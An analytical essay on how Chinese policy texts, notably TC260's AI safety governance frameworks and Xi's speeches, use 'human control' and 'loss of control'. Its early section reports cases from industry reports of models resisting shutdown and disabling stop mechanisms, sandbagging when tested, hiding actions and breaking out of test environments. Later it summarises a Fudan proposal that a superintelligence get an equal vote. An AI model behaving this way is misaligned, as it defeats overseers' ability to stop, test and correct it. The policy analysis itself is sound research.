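The term 失控 (loss of control) is itself ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of it for AI. In general use, the term can mean that something, such as a person or machine, fails to operate by set rules or as people wish, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage it. "Loss of control over the behaviour of agents" fits the first sense well, and the concern in the preface about self-improving AI is closer to the second.

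### Loss of control in all three classes

Version 3.0 has the same three classes of risk as version 2.0, but it no longer confines the risk of AI escaping control to one of them.

| Class | What it mainly covers | AI acting beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Faults in models, algorithms, data and computing | Models that take access without permission, get around safeguards, deceive testers or refuse instructions |
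| Application (应用) | Careless, improper and malicious use; agents, robots and cyberattacks | Agents that begin a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task |
| Secondary (衍生) | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that breaks away from human control |

The entry on inherent risks has changed most since version 1.0, which treated uncontrollable AI as a future risk. Version 3.0 adds a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" that draws on industry reports. According to these reports, some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the means of stopping them. Others recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

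TC260 writes that such behaviour poses new challenges for AI's "operational controllability" (操作可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性). In this box, "controllability" clearly includes people's power to direct and stop a machine that might work against them. In the 2018 standard on information technology, the same Chinese word referred to protecting users from the supplier.

The committee took the cases in the box from reports and did not name the models. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, Zheng Youde (2026) argues that individual cases under particular test conditions do not prove that AI in general has escaped control. Whether the behaviour would recur outside tests, and how much harm it would do, still needs to be assessed. Zheng nevertheless thinks that version 3.0 turns such behaviour into a risk that officials can identify, and that China and the United States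 could use it to compare how they test models.

The three classes also help interpret Xi's July phrase "inherent and secondary risks". Versions 1.0 and 3.0 list foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the inherent risks, and version 2.0 lists job losses and strain on electricity supplies among the secondary risks. The committee's categories can also include machines that resist their operators, but a reader can't infer from either term that Xi meant that danger.

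### How much is about ordinary risks

Most of version 3.0 is still about familiar problems. Of its 17 inherent risks, only one directly concerns models that act against people's instructions. Another, poor safety alignment during training, could contribute to such behaviour. The remaining 15 include invented facts, biased algorithms, badly labelled data and the export controls. The four risks listed specifically for agents are misuse of permissions, misunderstood or hijacked tasks, compromised tools and corrupted memory, and several of these require an outside attacker. Version 3.0 also uses 失控 for cases where one machine in a group of robots or driverless vehicles malfunctions and sets off a chain of accidents.

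The counts don't measure importance. In the first principle of version 3.0, TC260 mentioned risks to "human survival and development", whereas in version 1.0 it had mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights. It also called for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks and added a separate appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. Given these changes, the committee probably didn't see loss of control as a remote concern.

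Chinese media described more ordinary risks. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster 央广网, quotes an official of the regulator's data centre on contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the protection of personal information. It doesn't mention models that resist shutdown. Near the end, in a passage about international cooperation, unnamed experts say that China wants to help AI develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" direction. However, Wen stressed agents in the interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), because their online actions can now affect the physical world.

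Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, according to the version of Reuters' report on China's preparations that Channel NewsAsia published on 15 September. That fits the document, which includes AI that deceives its testers as one entry in a long list and gives a procedure for grading it.

### From 2026 back to 2023

The frameworks are useful evidence about the Initiative because the internet regulator published the Initiative and then guided a series of documents meant to carry it out. Version 1.0 came only eleven months after the Initiative and shares much of its fifth proposal, including explainability, predictability, traceability and testing by level of risk. TC260 listed AI that seizes control among the dangers to address, so people close to the Initiative evidently thought that danger fell within its scope.

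The link is weaker for the phrase itself. Version 1.0, the framework closest in time to the Initiative, mentions both the danger and "human control", but in separate places. The connection Hong described came in 2025, when Wang was presenting the focus on human control as a change of objective. If Wang was right that this focus was new in 2025, it is risky to attribute it to the 2023 Initiative.

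Version 3.0 has the clearest wording, but it is the weakest evidence of what the Initiative means by control. It was written in response to agents and self-improving models, which hardly figured in the debate of 2023, and its key sentence comes from Xi's speech of July 2026. TC260 is also a standards committee with no stated authority to interpret a diplomatic text, whereas the expert committee behind the 2021 code of ethics was formally responsible for interpreting its own norms.

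Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it had an official English translation. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. A domestic audience makes it more likely that the drafters meant what they wrote about loss of control, since they were not mainly trying to impress foreigners, but it also makes the framework a less direct guide to what diplomats were telling other governments. Version 3.0 is somewhat more outward-looking, since its principle on loss of control calls for international consensus.

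The frameworks are therefore much stronger evidence of what the phrase meant in 2026 than in 2023. By September 2026 an official committee had put "always under human control" under a heading about preventing loss of control, and the foreign ministry cited the document the next day when a journalist asked about AI risk. For 2023, the frameworks support only the claim that Chinese officials came, within a year, to associate the Initiative with AI escaping human control, as one danger among others. They don't show that the drafters chose the phrase with that danger in mind.

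## The case for each reading

Writers on Chinese AI policy read the two phrases in four ways. Some think officials want to govern how people use AI. Others think officials want to keep advanced AI from escaping human control. A third reading is that the drafters chose words broad enough for agencies and governments with different worries. A fourth is that "control" means the party-state's control over AI and its output. Two narrower readings, human decisions over weapons and independence from foreign suppliers, fit particular texts, but few people defend either as the general meaning.

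### Control of use

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gives the fullest account by someone with experience of Chinese diplomacy. In February 2025 she joined Yoshua Bengio on a panel about the science of AI safety, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains her answers in Chinese and English. Asked how people in China view the risks of AI, she said their concern lies on roughly two levels.

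One is risk in the application of the technology (技术应用中的风险). Fu placed the 2017 plan in this category, saying it had called for safe, controllable and sustainable development. She said AI was spreading through finance, city management, health care and research, and that the resulting risks urgently needed to be managed. The government had drawn on its experience of regulating the internet to issue laws and rules, trying to balance encouraging innovation with containing risk. Companies specialising in AI safety had also sprung up.

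The other is risk in the development of the technology (技术发展中的风险). She said China looks to future risks in this area and takes an active part in international cooperation. She included the 2023 Initiative, China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building under this heading. She added that China pays close attention to discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), that Chinese scientists broadly share their foreign colleagues' understanding, and that Bengio's International AI Safety Report had attracted attention in China.

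Fu called geopolitical interference a third level of concern. She recalled a discussion in Beijing in 2019 with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told them that people should be able to control the machines if China and the United States worked together with other countries. If countries used advanced AI against each other instead, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

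Fu's account is good evidence that "controllable" in the 2017 plan referred to how AI is used. All her examples at that level are of AI being used in the economy, and the plan's own list of risks supports the same reading. She was summarising, since she replaced "reliable" with "sustainable", and she no longer held office. But she knew how Chinese officials discuss the subject, and she volunteered the distinction.

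The same account is a problem for the view that "always under human control" is also about use, because Fu grouped the Initiative with future risks and AGI. A defender of that view could reply that she was listing China's diplomatic activities, since she also included a resolution on helping poorer countries acquire AI, which has little to do with machines escaping human control. The newspaper version of her remarks, Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, supports this reply because it describes the second level as "future AI risks and international cooperation". It also mentions the risks of "generative AI" where the Tsinghua texts have AGI. This was probably an editor's mistake, but it removed her clearest reference to very advanced systems.

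Neither version mentions the Initiative's clause on human control. Fu picked out its call for AI to serve good ends and its proposal for testing by level of risk. Her remarks show which group of concerns she associated with the Initiative as a whole, but they don't establish what the clause means.

The word 失控, "loss of control", can also refer to problems that arise when people use AI as a tool. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, uses it this way, alongside misuse, and uses other terms for the dangers of superintelligence. A Chinese reader could therefore take even Xi's July 2026 warning about 失控 to mean accidents with ordinary products, although the rest of his speech makes that reading too narrow.

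### Loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, reads Xi's speech the opposite way. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", and quotes as evidence his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

MIRI's quotation leaves out the middle of that sentence, where Xi first asks countries to keep AI's development beneficial and to make its oversight "precise and effective". In full, the sentence is about governments keeping up with a fast-moving technology. AI escaping human control is one thing they might have to prevent, but Xi's 失控 ("loss of control") has no subject, so the specific reference to AI escaping is MIRI's addition. The memo's quotation from his point on risk also starts after the phrase "inherent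 and secondary risks", which would have helped its case.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues more carefully, treating the two phrases separately. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he wrote that when leaders called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, the context suggested "national security and sovereign control over AI" more than the technical safety of systems. He described "always under human control", by contrast, as a central concern in AI safety circles. Its use in the 2021 code of ethics was, in his view, the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy, and the Initiative then gave it the top leadership's endorsement.

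The careers of several Chinese advisers support this argument:

- Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 code. In October 2023 Xue was a co-author, with Bengio and Hinton, of the paper that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.
- Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in 2018. In 2021 Gao and his co-authors discussed an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and wrote that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".
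- Zheng Nanning lectured to the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later Zheng warned of loss of control through AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

Zheng's warning weakens the argument that choosing an older specialist in computer vision for the 2025 session suggested little interest in newer dangers, but it doesn't show what Zheng told the Politburo. A Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes also launched in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as part of a shift towards more concrete talk of catastrophic risks.

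Advisers' opinions are only indirect evidence of what drafters meant, and the advisers disagreed. At the Shanghai conference of July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Other evidence suggests that officials gave loss of control a low priority. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes regulators as focused mainly on information security and content, and predicts that proposals about loss of control will gain little support.

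However, the word "control" can cover a risk that is a low priority, just as a building code can cover earthquakes in a city that rarely has them. The think tank listed loss of control as a problem for government, and its reason for ranking it low soon weakened. By September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee was describing models that had disabled their own shutdown mechanisms.

Some Chinese scholars take the danger seriously but still reject control as the answer. Yang and colleagues write that superintelligence raises the question of whether humanity can keep overall control and the leading role in setting values. They expect any attempt to confine such a system to fail, and they propose a contract between people and machines that both sides can revise. A system facing a moral conflict it cannot resolve would suspend its decision and refer the matter to a human committee.

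In their longer-term vision, a superintelligence would have a vote equal to that of a person who has refused all technological enhancement, because otherwise it would have no reason to keep to the contract. They conclude that the future of human-machine relations is not a matter of who controls whom. This is hard to reconcile with AI that stays "always under human control", yet they prepared the report for a forum at the same conference where Xi used the phrase. Xi's formula evidently didn't stop scholars at a leading state university from questioning whether lasting control is possible.

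### Words broad enough for everyone

The party's own commentaries are the best evidence that its language on AI can mean different things to different officials. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan compared two commentaries from the following weeks. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, three of the worries in the 2017 plan. An article in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

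Both commentaries supported the same decision. The first could have been written in 2017, but the second applied "controllability" to the models themselves. A labour official, a privacy regulator and a researcher worried about runaway AI could each read the decision as addressing their own concern.

Broad language is also useful abroad. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a study of AI governance through the UN, argue that deciding by consensus limits depth on sensitive subjects and may leave members with only minimal agreement. They were not discussing China's two phrases, but their argument fits them well. A government worried about drones and another worried about foreign chatbots can both sign a sentence about human control without saying which people should exercise it.

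China's internet regulator showed a similar wish to accommodate differences in July 2026. Its initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's forum.

None of this proves that the drafters were vague on purpose. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a draft report from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, offers a simpler explanation. It notes that people use similar and even interchangeable expressions for governing frontier AI because the core risks are still "awaiting definition" (待定义). On this account, drafters wrote broadly because nobody yet knew enough to be exact. The report's own definition of 失控 (loss of control) is also broad. It covers cases where technical defects cause AI to go out of control at any stage from development to use. Its examples include self-driving cars and robots, and it treats misuse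 separately.

Chinese diplomats knew how to be precise. In the weapons talks, they dismissed "meaningful human control" as vague in 2016 and proposed a definition with five features in 2018. The same ministry probably knew it was leaving human control undefined when it included a clause on it in the 2023 Initiative. But the weapons talks were about a possible treaty, in which a definition would have legal consequences, while the Initiative was a political declaration.

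The reading is therefore convincing about the effect of the words, but much less so about their purpose. It is also hard to disprove, because almost any general sentence would fit it. It is compatible with the other readings too, since people who agree on a broad phrase may each have a specific danger in mind.

### Political control

Those who read the phrases as political control point first to what the Chinese state enforces. China's early rules on algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations", and Sheehan explains that their aim was to prevent the spread of politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads abroad with them. Wang adds that China's proposals for global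 governance stress sovereignty and state control and leave little room for non-governmental groups.

On this view, the humans who exercise "human control" in China are officials, though the phrase sounds universal. Sheehan and Singer make this connection when they write of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control".

This reading fits the wording of the main texts badly. Chinese officials have plain terms for supervising content and use them often. The Third Plenum decision lists AI safety in a part on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covers generative AI content in a different section. Sheehan was confident that "AI safety" there didn't refer to content. The Initiative's clause is also an appeal to developers everywhere, and the party can't have expected an American company to put its models under Chinese supervision.

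A defender can answer that the Initiative asks suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, so each government would exercise control at home. That fairly describes the order China promotes, but it explains only who would control AI, not what that control is meant to prevent. A party that wants to supervise every chatbot also has good reason to fear a chatbot that nobody can switch off. Political control is more convincing as a motive for human control, and as the likely way of enforcing it in China, than as the meaning of the phrase.

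### The five tests applied

The table applies the questions about control, action, risk and official explanation to the five main texts.

| Question | 2017 plan | 2023 Initiative | April 2025 session | July 2026 speech | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | Not stated; a regulator in the section on supervision | Humankind | Not stated | Humankind | Humankind |
| What do they control? | AI's development and applications | AI | AI | AI | AI, including the behaviour of agents |
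| Who has to act? | Ministries and local governments | Developers, for human control; states, for "controllable" | Chinese officials | All countries | Developers, companies and users; the state, through laws and monitoring |
| Which risks are nearby? | Jobs, privacy, law, ethics, social stability | Unexplained and unpredictable systems, poor data | None named | Inherent and secondary risks, misuse; 失控 near the end | Misuse, agents out of control |
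| Is there an official explanation? | The section on supervision | A spokesperson's summary; Framework 1.0, in part | None of the phrase itself | Framework 3.0, in part | Its own entry on autonomous behaviour |

Fu connected "controllable" with applications, while Sheehan connected leaders' use of the phrase with national security and sovereign control. The 2017 plan mentions national security, but the paragraph containing the three-part phrase is mostly about social and legal disruption, so Fu's account fits the plan better. Sheehan's account fits the 2018 Politburo session more closely, because Xi used the phrase there in the same sentence as protecting national security.

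The Initiative's instruction to developers distinguishes most clearly between the readings. It supports the loss-of-control reading, because developers shape how a system behaves and the clause never mentions a regulator's permission or a user's purpose. But it doesn't show how extreme a failure the drafters had in mind.

The April 2025 text does not specify the risks, so it is compatible with every reading, but the Third Plenum decision of summer 2024 helps clarify them. For biosecurity, the plenum called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control", in a passage that also covered emergency response. Xi's measures for AI in 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern.

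The resemblance suggests that the leaders had come to see AI as a possible source of large public emergencies, whatever the cause. A politically awkward answer from a chatbot would not usually call for an emergency response, so this evidence counts against the political reading. It doesn't settle whether the concern was misuse or loss of control.

Framework 3.0 has a heading on "preventing loss of control", which favours reading "control" in the 2026 speech in the same sense. But a standards committee wrote the framework, and the committee also kept Xi's instruction to prevent misuse.

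### What the phrases require of anyone

A government can use "human control" to refer to preventing loss of control without committing itself to anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The Chinese texts are broader, because a system that its makers can't explain, or an agent that misbehaves until someone stops it, would already fall short of the standard they set. They are also less specific about what should happen next.

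None of the diplomatic texts contains a threshold. The Initiative calls for testing by level of risk but sets no levels. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line, according to AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*. A red line normally marks the point at which someone has to stop, but a developer can't tell from the phrase "human control" alone which ability or behaviour would cross it. Concordia AI has tried to be more exact in its framework for frontier AI, which has yellow and red lines for misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, according to Yang and colleagues.

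The standards committee has moved part of the way towards risk thresholds, though a grade becomes a threshold only when a rule attaches consequences to it. Version 2.0 of the committee's framework grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. According to Sheehan and Singer, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for such grading ten days after publishing the framework.

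None of the five main texts obliges a developer who can't guarantee human control to halt training or withdraw a model. The 2021 code gives people the power to stop an AI system at any time, and China's ambassador called for the same power at the Security Council in 2023, but neither the Initiative nor Xi's 2026 speech repeats this. The emergency controls in the frameworks are voluntary.

Checking compliance would be just as difficult. The Initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it provides for no inspector and requires no reports. This is unsurprising in an international setting, since Jiang and Jiang found that most UN instruments that apply directly to AI are guidelines, ethical norms and voluntary pledges, so nobody can be sure how far governments carry them out. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, also placed no new requirements on its signatories.

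Chinese regulators can be precise when they want to enforce something. Gu and colleagues report that companies registering a generative AI model have to meet figures such as a test bank of at least 4,000 questions and a pass rate of at least 95%. No text discussed here sets a comparable figure for human control. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the state has put more effort into controlling what models say than into making sure that people can stop them.

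China Media Project urges readers to judge China's promises on AI safety by the observable failures that remain unresolved, and not to be impressed by the number of its rules and discussions. This is a sound test of China's commitment but a poor guide to what its texts mean, since governments often name dangers they have not yet regulated. The test matters more because, according to the Asia Society, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and not as a research priority of their own. They will therefore probably do little about human control until a rule requires it.

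Such a rule is more likely to come from the standards system than from diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its frameworks into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States has with its voluntary guidance. The committee's January 2025 draft list already included standards on loss of control, according to AI Safety in China. Even a finished standard would bind only developers subject to Chinese rules, while the Initiative and Xi's speech call for human control everywhere.
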